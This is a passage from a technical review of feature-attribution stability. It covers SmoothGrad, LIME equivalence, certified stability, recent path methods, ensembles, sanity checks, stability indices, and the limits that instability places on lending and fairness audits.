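Fifty copies can still leave a lot of sampling error. At (1, 1.01) with $\sigma=0.1$, the expected attributions are 0.53 for $x_1$ and 0.47 for $x_2$, but $x_2$ would lead in about 29% of runs. SmoothGrad is therefore somewhat less sensitive to the input than the plain gradient, but it adds explainer noise that the plain gradient doesn't have. More copies would reduce this noise.

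Noise can also push pixels outside their valid range. If black is the lowest possible value, half of the noisy copies of a black pixel fall below it. *AdaptGrad* (2024) measures the probability that a noisy value falls out of range, reports proportions of up to 12.6%, and proposes adaptive sampling to reduce it.

Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, directly measured how much SmoothGrad helps. They trained small neural networks on three tabular datasets and moved each of 1,000 test cases a short distance in 50 random directions. The table shows the largest normalised change in the attribution, averaged over cases. Reveal-IG is their own method, described below.

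| Explainer | Bike rentals | California house prices | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 30.1 | 80.6 | 21.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 13.1 | 38.8 | 7.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 6.4 | 13.9 | 5.5 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.1 | 8.6 | 3.9 |
| LIME | 2.0 | 12.7 | 3.0 |
| Reveal-IG | 2.5 | 6.8 | 2.2 |

SmoothGrad cut the sensitivity of plain gradients by a factor of 2.1 to 2.8. Integrated gradients were steadier than SmoothGrad and needed no random copies of the input. On the bike data, LIME was the steadiest method but came last on all three tests of whether a method's scores matched the model's behaviour.

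### The link to LIME and the stability bound

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* proves that SmoothGrad and a simplified LIME have the same target quantity. The simplified version, C-LIME, draws normally distributed copies around the input and fits an ordinary linear regression to the model's outputs. It does not weight the copies, bin the features or select among them. With unlimited copies $a$, both methods give feature $i$ the score

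$$\phi_i=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a_i,f(a))}{\sigma^2}$$

For the function $\max(0,x-1)$ at $x=1$, SmoothGrad and a linear regression fitted to the noisy copies give the same score. Half of the copies fall where the slope is 0 and half where it is 1, so SmoothGrad's score is ½. The covariance between the copies and the outputs is $\sigma^2/2$, and the variance of the copies is $\sigma^2$, so the regression slope is also ½.

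This equivalence lets the paper prove one stability bound for both methods. If the length of the model's gradient never exceeds $G$, then

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|\le\frac{cG}{\sigma}\,\|x-x'\|$$

for a constant $c$. Doubling the noise halves the bound, and the number of features does not enter. The paper gives $c=\tfrac12$, which is too small. For $f(x)=|x|$, where $G=1$, the smoothed slope changes at a rate of $0.80/\sigma$ at zero. A constant of $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, is enough in general.

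The bound applies to the quantity that SmoothGrad and C-LIME estimate, so an analyst needs enough perturbed copies of the input to estimate it closely. According to the paper, the number of copies that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of features for SmoothGrad, but faster than the number of features for C-LIME. One backward pass through a network gives the derivatives for all features, whereas an ordinary regression on the 150,528 colour values of a photograph needs at least that many copies. In the paper's experiments, both methods needed fewer copies than the theory requires. These results don't cover standard LIME, which also uses weighting and feature selection.

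### What certified stability guarantees

Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee called a stability certificate. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) certifies that a prediction stays the same, not that an attribution does. The method uses the attribution scores to select a set of features, hides the rest, and checks whether the predicted class stays the same when more features are revealed. In one example, a network recognises a goldfish from the highest-scoring quarter of an image's patches, but predicts an axolotl when one more patch is added.

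To obtain a guarantee, they replace the original classifier $h$ with an average over randomly masked inputs, in which each feature stays visible with probability $\lambda$:

$$f(x)=\mathbb E_s\,h(x\odot s),\qquad P(s_i=1)=\lambda$$

Here $s$ is a list of zeros and ones that hides or keeps each feature. Revealing one more feature matters only in the fraction $\lambda$ of masks that keep it, so no class probability can change by more than $\lambda$. The gap between the two most probable classes, $p_A-p_B$, therefore shrinks by at most $2\lambda$ per added feature, and the prediction is safe for up to

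$$r=\frac{p_A-p_B}{2\lambda}$$

additions. A second guarantee starts from the full input and covers the removal of up to $r$ unselected features, with the gap measured on the full input.

Suppose a smoothed lending model receives only the selected features, keeps each one with probability $\lambda=1/4$, and assigns a probability of 0.9 to refusal and 0.1 to approval. Then $r=1.6$, so the certificate covers one additional feature. If the model were completely certain, the certificate would still cover only two. Certifying ten additions would require $\lambda\le 1/20$, so the classifier would have to work with at most 5% of its input features on average.

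Xue and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small. Under the formula, a larger guarantee requires hiding more of the input, so the loss can't be negligible for every model and radius. The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier, and it doesn't establish that the explanation is informative, because selecting every feature is perfectly stable by this definition. Retraining the model or slightly changing the input could still produce a different selection.

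*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) proposes a weaker guarantee, based on the share of random additions of up to $r$ features that leave the predicted class unchanged. An analyst can estimate this share by sampling additions and querying the original model, so certification itself does not reduce the model's accuracy. By a standard bound, 150 samples are enough to estimate the share to within 0.1 with 90% confidence. But if the share is 95%, some additions still change the prediction, and someone deliberately looking for one may find it.

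### Two path methods from 2026

Two recent methods modify integrated gradients to reduce the influence of irregular gradients. The evidence for each comes from its own authors.

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, follow the usual path from a baseline to the input. At each step, their method (ERIG) divides the change in the model's output among the pixels according to the weights

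$$w_i=\frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}$$

where $g_i$ is the derivative for pixel $i$. A small $\tau$ concentrates the credit on the pixels with the largest derivatives, and a large $\tau$ spreads it almost evenly. Myana and colleagues compared values from 0.001 to 1,000 and settled on 3.

ERIG was reportedly about 47 times as stable as the next-best method, averaged over 11 image networks and several measures. Much of this figure may reflect how evenly ERIG spreads its scores. If an output rises by 1 and a method gives all the credit to one of 150,528 colour values, the list of scores has a Euclidean length of 1. If the method divides the credit evenly, the length is $1/\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 0.0026. Any measure of absolute change then falls too, even if the explanation is no better.

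One of their measures corrects for this by dividing the change in the scores by their overall size. On that measure, ERIG was 1.4 to 12.7 times as stable as the next-best method across six ImageNet networks. When they searched for changes that would disturb the attribution but not the prediction, ERIG's advantage over integrated gradients and one related method ranged from 3.6 to 63 times. The improvement therefore looks real, but it varies much more than one would expect from the headline figure.

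ERIG's maps also retain useful information. In an insertion test, which restores the highest-scored pixels first, ERIG scored 0.49 on ResNet101, compared with 0.40 for integrated gradients and 0.18 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad had the lowest score on all six networks.

Murphy and Shrestha's tests on ResNet-50 suggest that SmoothGrad's difficulty lies partly in the signs of its attributions. They combined insertion and deletion into one score. SmoothGrad beat integrated gradients by 0.165 to 0.080 when they ranked pixels by absolute attribution, but lost by 0.020 to 0.076 when they used only positive attributions. SmoothGrad may therefore be useful for finding where the network is sensitive, but may not be for finding what supports the prediction.

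Myana and colleagues also applied SmoothGrad on top of ERIG. By the relative measure, this made the explanations less stable on four of the six networks. They used only ten noisy copies and 20 path steps to limit computation, so sampling error may have outweighed any benefit from smoothing.

Reveal-IG replaces the path between two inputs with a path between two distributions. For images, it starts with broad random noise and gradually narrows the distribution around the picture. Each pixel's score is the total effect of its part in this change on the model's average output. For tabular data, the method starts with values drawn from the whole dataset and gives increasing weight to values close to those of the input being explained. The image distribution never narrows to a single picture, so the scores add up to a change in the average output for noisy versions of the picture rather than to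 the exact prediction.

Reveal-IG was the most stable method on two of the three tabular datasets and the second most stable on the third. Murphy and Shrestha also call its image attributions stable, but none of their image tests measured stability under small changes to the image. The tests covered insertion and deletion, location, and agreement with the effects of removing pixels. In the agreement test on ResNet-50, Reveal-IG's correlation was 0.080, more than twice the next-best method's 0.036 but still very weak. Murphy and Shrestha selected the final noise level on the same images they used to compare methods, which could favour Reveal-IG slightly.

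The method takes about seven times as long as integrated gradients on images. On the bike data, it takes about 1.5 seconds per explanation, compared with 1 to 3 milliseconds for integrated gradients, KernelSHAP and LIME. It also draws each feature independently, so, like SHAP with independent filling, it can query the model on implausible applicants.

### Averages over retrained models

Suppose each of $M$ retrained models gives a feature a score with variance $s^2$, and any two of these scores have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of a sum is the sum of the $M$ variances and the $M(M-1)$ covariances, so the variance of the average is

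$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar\phi)=\frac{Ms^2+M(M-1)\rho s^2}{M^2}=s^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

With $s^2=1$ and $\rho=0.3$, the results are as follows.

| Number of models | Variance of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.44 |
| 25 | 0.328 |
| 100 | 0.307 |
| Unlimited | 0.3 |

The first few models reduce the variance a lot, but no number of them can bring it below 0.3. If the models share their training records and differ only in their random seeds, their scores are independent once the records are fixed, so the correlation $\rho$ is the share of the total variance that comes from the records. Two ensembles of 25 models trained on the same records would agree closely, because the seeds contribute only 0.028 to the variance of each average. An ensemble trained on another sample of borrowers could still give a noticeably different average.

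### Whether the average describes a model

Attributions averaged over several models may not describe any of them. For example, the average for the models $2a$ and $2b$ is (1, 1), which would mislead an applicant if the lender had used $2a$ to refuse them.

This objection does not apply if the lender deploys the ensemble. Gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP are linear in the model, provided the baseline or background stays the same, so the attribution for an average of several models equals the average of their attributions. The average of $2a$ and $2b$ is $a+b$, and its scores are exactly (1, 1). *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* proves the same property for SmoothGrad and C-LIME. The equality fails if the lender averages absolute scores or ranks, or if the models decide by majority vote while the analyst explains their average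 probability.

Selective ensembles, which Emily Black, Klas Leino and Matt Fredrikson introduced in 2021, can abstain from making a prediction. Several models are trained from different random starting points and vote on each case, and the ensemble abstains unless the majority is large enough to pass a statistical test. With ten models and a two-sided test at the 5% level, at least nine would have to agree.

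Black, Leino and Fredrikson found that their ensembles had more consistent attributions and predictions. The test uses only the votes, though. The models $2a$ and $2b$ would vote the same way on every applicant whose two debt scores match, so the ensemble would not abstain, however much its members' explanations differed. When the ensemble does abstain, the lender needs another way to decide the case.

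An average can also be appropriate when the claim is about the data rather than a deployed model. For example, a researcher may want to know whether the lender's records favour one agency's score. The average attribution of (1, 1) correctly favours neither, but it is the same whether half the models are $2a$ and half $2b$ or all are $a+b$. If half the models give a feature a score of 1 and half give it −1, the average is zero and the feature looks irrelevant. The researcher therefore also needs the spread of the scores.

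In 2023, *Partial Order in Chaos*, by Gabriel Laberge and colleagues, proposed a different summary, which ranks one feature above another only if every sufficiently accurate model agrees and leaves the remaining pairs unordered. Suppose the models $2a$, $2b$ and $a+b$ each gain the same term for missed payments, giving that feature a score of 3 in all three. The summary would place missed payments above both debt scores and leave the order of the debt scores open. This gives up a complete ranking, as Caraker and colleagues do by reporting ties.

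Any order that holds in every model also holds in their average, but an average can rank income above loan amount even when 40% of the models have the opposite order. Reporting only orders that hold in every model avoids this overstatement, but the result then depends on which models count as sufficiently accurate and how many of them an analyst examines. If an order reverses in 1% of these models, it will hold in all of 25 randomly chosen models about 78% of the time, but in all of 500 less than 1% of the time. Laberge and colleagues avoid this sampling problem by using types of model, such as additive models, for which they can analyse the whole set of sufficiently accurate ones.

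### Averages over methods

Averaging over methods is the hardest of the three to justify, because explainers often estimate different quantities. For the lender's risk score $2m-0.1w$, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gave missed payments a score of 6 and income a score of −4. SHAP gave them 4 and 5 when it compared the applicant with approved applicants. The averages are 5 and 0.5. Because this model is linear, those are also the exact scores for a comparison with someone halfway between the two reference points, who has missed half a payment and earns 45,000. Neither method made that comparison, and the average hides that they gave income opposite signs.

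Including the gradient makes even less sense, because its scores are in different units. Rescaling each list or averaging the ranks fixes the units, but the average still combines measures of different things.

An average of attribution methods can't be more sensitive to the input than its most sensitive component, but it can easily be more sensitive than its least sensitive one. For example, when the input to $\min(x_1,x_2)$ changes from (1, 1.01) to (1.01, 1), the average of the gradient and SHAP scores changes from (¾, ¼) to (¼, ¾). This is half as much as the gradient changes, while the SHAP scores don't change at all.

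Averaging is reasonable when several methods estimate the same quantity and their errors are at least partly independent. Two sampling versions of SHAP meet these conditions if they use the same background data and the same rule for absent features. But if an exact algorithm is available, averaging its result with a noisy estimate only adds error.

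## What a stability check can and cannot detect

In a stability check, an analyst recomputes an attribution under stated perturbations, compares the results with a threshold, and relies on the attribution only if it passes. The check can therefore lead the analyst to report no scores, whereas averaging several attributions always produces a list of scores, however much the attributions disagree.

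### The steps of a check

1. State the claim that will rest on the attribution.
2. Measure how well the model predicts on held-out data, and stop if it predicts poorly.
3. Choose perturbations that should leave the claim true.
4. Choose a measure of agreement and a reference level, such as the agreement between random rankings.
5. Set the threshold before looking at the results.
6. Recompute the attribution, then report the claim, report a tie, or withhold the claim.

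Screening models for accuracy before perturbing anything follows the statistician Bin Yu's work on predictability and stability. Screening comes first because a useless model can have very stable explanations. If a lender scores applicants by multiplying their house number by three, the house number will be the main reason for the score in every run, but a researcher will learn nothing about default. Screening matters mainly for claims about the world, since an applicant refused by a poor model still needs to know why.

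The claim determines which perturbations are fair.

| Claim | Changes that should leave it true | Change that may overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| This model refused this applicant mainly because of missed payments | The explainer's random draws, trivial rounding of the inputs | Retraining |
| Paying on time will still help if the applicant reapplies next year | Retraining, routine updates | A new lending policy |
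| Missed payments are among the best predictors of default | Resampled records, other accurate models | A different population |

Whether a claim passes a stability check depends on the number of recomputations as well as the threshold. Suppose a lender requires a claim to hold in at least 95% of recomputations, and one claim would hold in only 90% of them in the long run. That claim passes about 39% of the time with 20 recomputations and about 6% of the time with 100.

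A lender can sometimes still report part of an explanation that fails the check. If missed payments and income are the top two features in every run but keep swapping places, the lender can report them as tied. But if the top three features keep changing, or a feature switches between raising and lowering the risk, the runs don't agree on anything the lender could report.

### Stable explanations that mislead

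An explainer that returns the same list for every applicant and every model passes any stability check. In an experiment close to this extreme, Sengupta and colleagues scored four explainers for stability over time, with 1 as the maximum, and trained a linear model on the features each explainer ranked highest. The table shows the share of variance ($R^2$) that the linear model explained.

| Explainer | Stability over time | $R^2$ with its top features |
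|---|---|---|
| Same scores for every input | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Average attribution | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Scores based only on the label | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Gradient times input | 0.21 | 0.87 |

The least stable of these four explainers found the features most useful for prediction, and choosing by stability would have led to one of the two worst on that measure. This doesn't mean instability is desirable, and predictive usefulness is not the same as faithfulness.

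An explainer can also respond to the input and still be consistently wrong, as SHAP can be with K-Means backgrounds.

Stability checks can also miss shortcuts. In *Reliability-Oriented Evaluation of Explanation Signals under Real and Synthetic Stress Tests*, Alshanti built a synthetic dataset with a misleading correlation in the training data. Logistic regression and a random forest had the same top five features on this dataset, and their rankings were about as stable across resampled runs as on a comparable dataset without that correlation. The explanations changed much more when Alshanti reversed the correlation in the test data. For the random forest, the scores changed by 69% of their total size, compared with 8% when the ordinary dataset was perturbed.

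Alshanti had to know where the shortcut was in order to detect it. An auditor who adds a little random noise to every input would probably not reverse the correlation behind the shortcut.

Deletion tests, which remove the highest-scored features, assess faithfulness more directly than stability checks do. But the altered inputs can differ from the training data, and *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2026) describes this mismatch as a major concern.

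### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reversed the stability check by making changes that should alter an explanation and looking for methods whose maps stayed the same.

In the first test, they replaced an image network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, until no trained layer remained. They also randomised single layers and left the others intact. In the second test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it reproduced more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. The network trained on shuffled labels did no better than guessing on test images, which is why the accuracy screen has to use held-out data.

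| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changed | Map changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changed | Map changed and became more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | Map hardly changed | Map changed but still covered most of the digit |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Outline survived, signs did not | Outline survived, signs changed |

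Adebayo and colleagues concluded that plain gradients and Grad-CAM pass, while guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM fail. They compared the failing methods to an edge detector, which also draws a convincing outline of a bird without using a model or training data.

The mixed result for gradient times input arises because the method gives every pixel with a value of 0 a score of 0, whatever the network. Suppose 80% of an image's pixels are black, with a value of 0, and the rest are white, with a value of 1. If two unrelated networks give the white pixels independent scores that are equally likely to be positive or negative, the rank correlation of the absolute scores is still 0.98, because both maps rank the same 80% of pixels last. The correlation of the signed scores is 0. A heat map that shows only absolute values would therefore look almost the same for any network.

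The choice of measure also affects which methods pass. On ImageNet, the SSIM between Grad-CAM's maps before and after randomisation was among the highest, close to that of the two methods that failed. An analyst using only an SSIM threshold would have rejected Grad-CAM as well.

Other researchers have widely adopted these tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both to networks that locate objects in images. On chest X-rays, XRAI was the most repeatable method but failed the random-weights test, a failure that a stability check alone would have missed.

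### Objections to randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can decide the result of a sanity check. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight it. An untrained network may also respond most strongly to the digit because nothing else is there. The maps for the trained and untrained networks then match, even if the method describes both networks correctly.

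One study used tasks in which the correct map should differ from an untrained network's map. In one task, a network learned to recognise which digit images had their bottom half deleted. On ordinary digits, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for this network and an untrained one.

In another experiment, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the shape. Both reached 99% accuracy, and each network's maps highlighted the object it was trained to classify. They also placed two photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to classify only the one from the first group of labels. Its maps highlighted the espresso, while those of untrained networks highlighted both. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation did equally well throughout.

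These experiments refute the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model, although most of the evidence consists of example maps. The method still has a practical problem on ordinary images with a single object. If its map looks the same for a trained and an untrained network, a developer can't use the map to notice that training has failed. Yona and Greenfeld propose running the test over a range of tasks, but they doubt that it can do much to distinguish existing methods, since both methods passed their version.

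Binder and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, criticise the version of the randomization test that starts at the output. One difficulty is that the lower layers keep their trained weights until late in the test. Suppose these layers produce two signals, of size 10 and 0.1, and the analyst replaces the two weights above them with independent draws from the same normal distribution. The larger signal still contributes more to the output in 99.4% of draws. A faithful map should therefore keep highlighting the part of the image behind that signal, but its similarity to the original map would count against it in the test.

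An uninformative explainer can also pass the test. One that returned fresh random scores for every network would pass, because its maps before and after randomisation would be unrelated. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports a low rank correlation after randomising its image model and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but the result shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

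Running both a stability check and a randomisation test catches more faults than running either alone, because random scores would fail the first and an explainer that returned the same list for every model would fail the second. An explainer with meaningless scores could still pass both. For example, if it used the model's weights to seed a random number generator, it would return the same list on every rerun and a different one for every new network.

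### A filter with two error rates

A stability check, like a medical screening test, can pass wrong explanations and reject right ones. Suppose half of 200 explanations are right, and the check passes 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. It then passes 80 right explanations and 40 wrong ones, so 67% of those that pass are right. It also rejects 20 right explanations.

If $t$ is the share of right explanations that pass and $w$ the share of wrong ones, then

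$$\frac{\text{right}}{\text{wrong}}\ \text{after}=\frac{t}{w}\times\frac{\text{right}}{\text{wrong}}\ \text{before}$$

In the example, the check doubles the odds that an explanation is right, from 1:1 to 2:1. How much this helps depends heavily on the share of explanations that were right before the check. If only 10% were right, 16 right and 72 wrong explanations would pass the same check, so 82% of those that passed would be wrong.

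The check adds nothing if right and wrong explanations pass at the same rate ($t = w$), and it does harm if wrong explanations pass more often. For example, if 60% of right explanations and 90% of wrong ones passed, filtering would lower the share of right ones from 50% to 40%. This could happen if some of the explanations came from a stable but biased method.

A second check with the same error rates would raise the odds to 4:1, but only if its errors were independent of the first check's. Two versions of the same stability test tend to pass the same wrong explanations. A deletion test is more likely to add information after a stability check.

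#### Evidence that filtering helps

Few experiments measure these error rates, because that requires knowing which explanations are right. Alshanti's supplement reports results for a filter on a public dataset of 178 wines with 13 features. A run passed only if it met three conditions:

- Its feature ranking was similar to the ranking in the first run.
- Its scores changed little when Alshanti perturbed the test data.
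- Logistic regression and a random forest shared enough of their top five features.

Alshanti tried the filter on two data splits, with 40 runs on each. The pass rates in the last two rows are derived from the reported counts and percentages.

| | One split | Another split |
|---|---|---|
| Error before filtering | 14 of 40 (35.0%) | 18 of 40 (45.0%) |
| Runs that passed | 15 (37.5%) | 7 (17.5%) |
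| Error after filtering | 1 of 15 (6.7%) | 0 of 7 |
| Share of right runs that passed | 14 of 26 (54%) | 7 of 22 (32%) |
| Share of wrong runs that passed | 1 of 14 (7%) | 0 of 18 |

The error rate falls a lot after filtering, but so few runs passed that the remaining error rate is very uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals before and after filtering overlap in both columns. In the first column, the interval is 22.1% to 50.5% before filtering and 1.2% to 29.8% afterwards.

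Comparing the runs that passed with the rejected runs is a better test here than overlap, because the runs that passed are a subset of all the runs. There was 1 error among the 15 runs that passed and 13 among the 25 rejected. If the runs were independent, selecting 15 at random would give one error or none about 0.4% of the time. But they are not independent, because they came from 20 seeds and two kinds of model on a single fixed split. If most of the errors came from one kind of model, a filter that mostly rejected that kind would produce the same figures.

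Neither the supplement nor the abstract of the main paper defines an audit error, so it is unclear what the filter reduced. The supplement also reports a top-five Jaccard similarity of 0.571 between the two models on the wine data. The stated procedure compares only one pair of top-five lists, and no single pair can produce that value. The result is a reason to study filters further, but even if the reported figures are correct, the filter rejected almost half of the right runs in one split and two thirds in the other.

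### What three recent indices measure

Several groups have proposed a single score that an analyst could use as the threshold in a check. The table compares three of them.

| Index | What it perturbs | Validation against known answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution separability | Nothing except the explainer's random draws | Known feature weights, used only to vary the gaps between features |
| Credibility Index via Explanation Stability (CIES) | Numeric inputs, by about 3% | None; compared with other stability scores |
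| Explanation Reliability Index (ERI) | Inputs, duplicated features, model versions, the population, steps in time | Some simulated systems with known causes |

All three give their maximum to an explainer that always returns the same list of distinct scores.

#### Attribution separability

Conti and colleagues convert the overlap between two features' score distributions into a distance from 0 to 1, then count how many of the highest-ranked features are at least 0.9 apart. If the noise is normal and equal for both features, a distance of 0.9 corresponds to a gap of about 2.7 standard deviations. Two such features would be ranked in the wrong order in about 3% of runs if their errors were independent, so 0.9 is a fairly strict threshold.

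The threshold can fail when one feature's score is noisier than the other's. If the two scores have the same average but one varies 12 times as much, the distance exceeds 0.9, even though each feature scores higher in half of the runs. Conti and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that explainers can reach the index's maximum by always giving the same arbitrary scores, so an analyst should combine the index with other measures.

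#### CIES

Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, designed CIES for business users, who mostly look at the top few reasons. Each feature has a weight $w_i$ proportional to 1 divided by its original rank. With $\phi$ for the original scores and $\phi'$ for the scores after adding noise, the index is

$$\mathrm{CIES}=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\text{average of }\sum_i w_i|\phi_i-\phi'_i|}{\sum_i w_i|\phi_i|}\right)$$

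CIES can miss a change in the main reason for a prediction. In the earlier example, the four scores changed from (0.31, 0.30, 0.29, 0.02) to (0.29, 0.30, 0.31, 0.02), and the top feature dropped to third. CIES is still 0.95, and Văduva and colleagues treat values above 0.8 as high credibility.

The CIES paper tested the score on three datasets about customers, borrowers and employees, with four kinds of tree model. It claims that CIES tells models apart better than a version with equal weights, because the two scores differed significantly in all 24 comparisons. A difference between two scores doesn't show that either is better at this. On average, CIES separated the most and least stable models by 0.08, while equal weights separated them by 0.13.

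The amount of noise may also be smaller than it sounds. According to the published algorithm, the software rescales each feature and then adds noise of 3% of the rescaled value. If rescaling subtracts the mean, applicants near the average get almost no noise. For example, with a mean income of 45,000 and a standard deviation of 20,000, someone who earns 46,000 would get noise with a standard deviation of 30, rather than 1,380, which is 3% of their income.

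CIES also doesn't require predictions to stay the same. For random forests, its correlation with the stability of the predicted probability was 0.72, so a low score may reflect a change in the prediction. For the other three kinds of model, the correlation was between 0.33 and 0.44.

When Văduva and colleagues added synthetic examples of employees who had left, LightGBM, a boosted-tree model, rose in accuracy from 86.4% to 87.4%, but its average CIES fell from 0.94 to 0.70. A screen for accuracy would have passed both versions, so it can't replace the stability check.

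#### ERI

Sengupta and colleagues measure the average change $\Delta$ in an explanation under each kind of perturbation and convert it to

$$\mathrm{ERI}=\frac{1}{1+\Delta}$$

If $\Delta$ is an ordinary distance between scores, ERI depends on the units. A change of 0.01 in probability gives an ERI of 0.99, but the same change written as one percentage point gives 0.50. A threshold on ERI therefore needs a fixed scale or a unitless measure, such as cosine distance.

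The test with duplicated features can penalise a correct explanation. Suppose the model is $a+b$, where $a$ and $b$ are two credit agencies' scores, both equal to 1. Each score has a SHAP value of 1. If an analyst merges them into one feature equal to 2, that feature has a SHAP value of 2. Under the definition by Sengupta and colleagues, the analyst drops one of the two original SHAP values, compares the other with 2, and records a change of 1, even though both explanations are correct for the features they describe.

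Their main results table also contains an error, giving SHAP a change of −0.29 across model versions in one dataset, even though the change is measured as a distance and can't be negative.

The simulations by Sengupta and colleagues come closest to a test against known answers. In one, integrated gradients' scores for five features had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the features' true effects. The researchers conclude that high reliability strongly predicts causal usefulness. But their causal tests also included mutual information, a measure of statistical association that they call causally uninformative. In the summary of those tests, it scored 0.94 for stability under noise and integrated gradients scored 0.99, so both would have passed a threshold of 0.9.

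## What instability implies for audits based on attributions

An attribution-based audit uses feature attributions as evidence for a conclusion about a model. How much instability damages the audit depends on that conclusion, which is usually one of these four claims:

- The reasons a lender gave for a decision were the main ones.
- The model does not rely on a protected trait, such as race, or on proxies for it.
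- The model relies on relevant evidence, such as the collapsed lung in an X-ray and not the chest drain.
- The training procedure reliably produces models that avoid protected traits and use relevant evidence.

### The argument for distrust

The case against such audits has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An attribution supports a claim only if it survives changes that are irrelevant to the claim.
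2. Attributions often do not survive such changes.
3. Attributions therefore often do not support the claims that auditors base on them.

The first premise is reasonable if "supports" means "is enough to establish", but too strong if it means "provides any evidence at all". Hwang and colleagues took the feature with the highest average score over five SHAP runs and checked how often it came first in a single run. For one kind of neural network, it did so about 96 to 97% of the time on German Credit and Diabetes, but only 70% of the time on Give Me Some Credit. A single run on Give Me Some Credit is still evidence about the main reason, but too weak to settle a dispute with an applicant.

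Whether the second premise holds depends on which changes are irrelevant, and that differs between claims.

| Claim | Explainer noise, trivial input changes | Retraining, resampling | Model updates, new populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reasons for one decision | Weaken the evidence | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| No reliance on a protected trait or proxy | Weaken the evidence | Irrelevant for the audited model | Require a new audit |
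| Use of relevant evidence | Weaken the evidence | Irrelevant for the audited model | Require a new audit |
| Reliable training procedure | Add noise to every measurement | Bear directly on the claim | Limit how long the result holds |

Many SHAP and LIME explanations of a single decision are unstable when computed as lenders ordinarily would. Using more samples or an exact algorithm fixes most of this instability, provided the lender also reports near-ties between features as ties and states which background data it used.

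Claims about proxies usually concern the whole model, so auditors average attribution scores over many applicants. Averaging cancels part of the explainer noise, so a carefully computed global score often changes little when the explainer is rerun. Retraining can reverse the order of a proxy and a legitimate feature, and the claimed impossibility result for fairness audits rests on such reversals. But retraining doesn't change what the audited model does.

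When auditors use attributions to check whether a model relies on relevant evidence, their results vary partly with the explainer. Elangovan and Ting advise naming the explainer, which makes a claim of stability more accurate, but a stable attribution map can still be unfaithful to the model.

The second premise most weakens claims about a training procedure, but variation in attributions across retrained models can itself be a finding. If five of 25 retrained models rely heavily on a neighbourhood score and the rest do not, correct attributions should differ, and the auditor should report that the procedure is unreliable. A single model can't show that the procedure is reliable, however stable its explanations are. To show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of retrained models would pass a test, an auditor needs 59 independently retrained models that all pass it.

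### What stability cannot repair

An auditor may be unable to answer their question from an attribution, even if it is exact and identical on every run. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and an applicant earns 40,000. Income is the only feature, so its SHAP score is the applicant's predicted risk minus the average predicted risk in the background data. The table shows four possible models.

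| Model | Applicant's risk | Average background risk | SHAP score of income | Effect of earning slightly more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Risk falls |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Risk rises |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Risk falls |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Risk stays the same |

Models A and B have the same score but call for opposite advice to the applicant. Model C has a score of zero although its output depends on income. The score combines the model's output for this applicant with its output for people who may earn very different amounts, so it does not determine how the output changes at incomes close to 40,000.

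Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this. Their theorem covers methods that are complete, so that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem treats an audit as a test between two hypotheses, for example that a small rise in income increases the risk or that it lowers it. Specificity is the test's lowest probability of accepting the first hypothesis over all models for which it is true, and sensitivity is its lowest probability of rejecting it over all models for which the second is true. For any test that uses only the attribution,

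$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

A coin toss, which ignores the model, already reaches a sum of 1. The theorem requires that some of the background data lie outside the range of values the auditor is asking about, and that the type of model be flexible enough to behave one way inside that range and another way outside it. Reasonably large neural networks are flexible enough, but linear models are not.

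This worst-case result shows that some pair of models defeats every test, but real training might rarely produce such pairs. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range, recorded how the output changed, and checked whether the attributions predicted the change. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did well on images.

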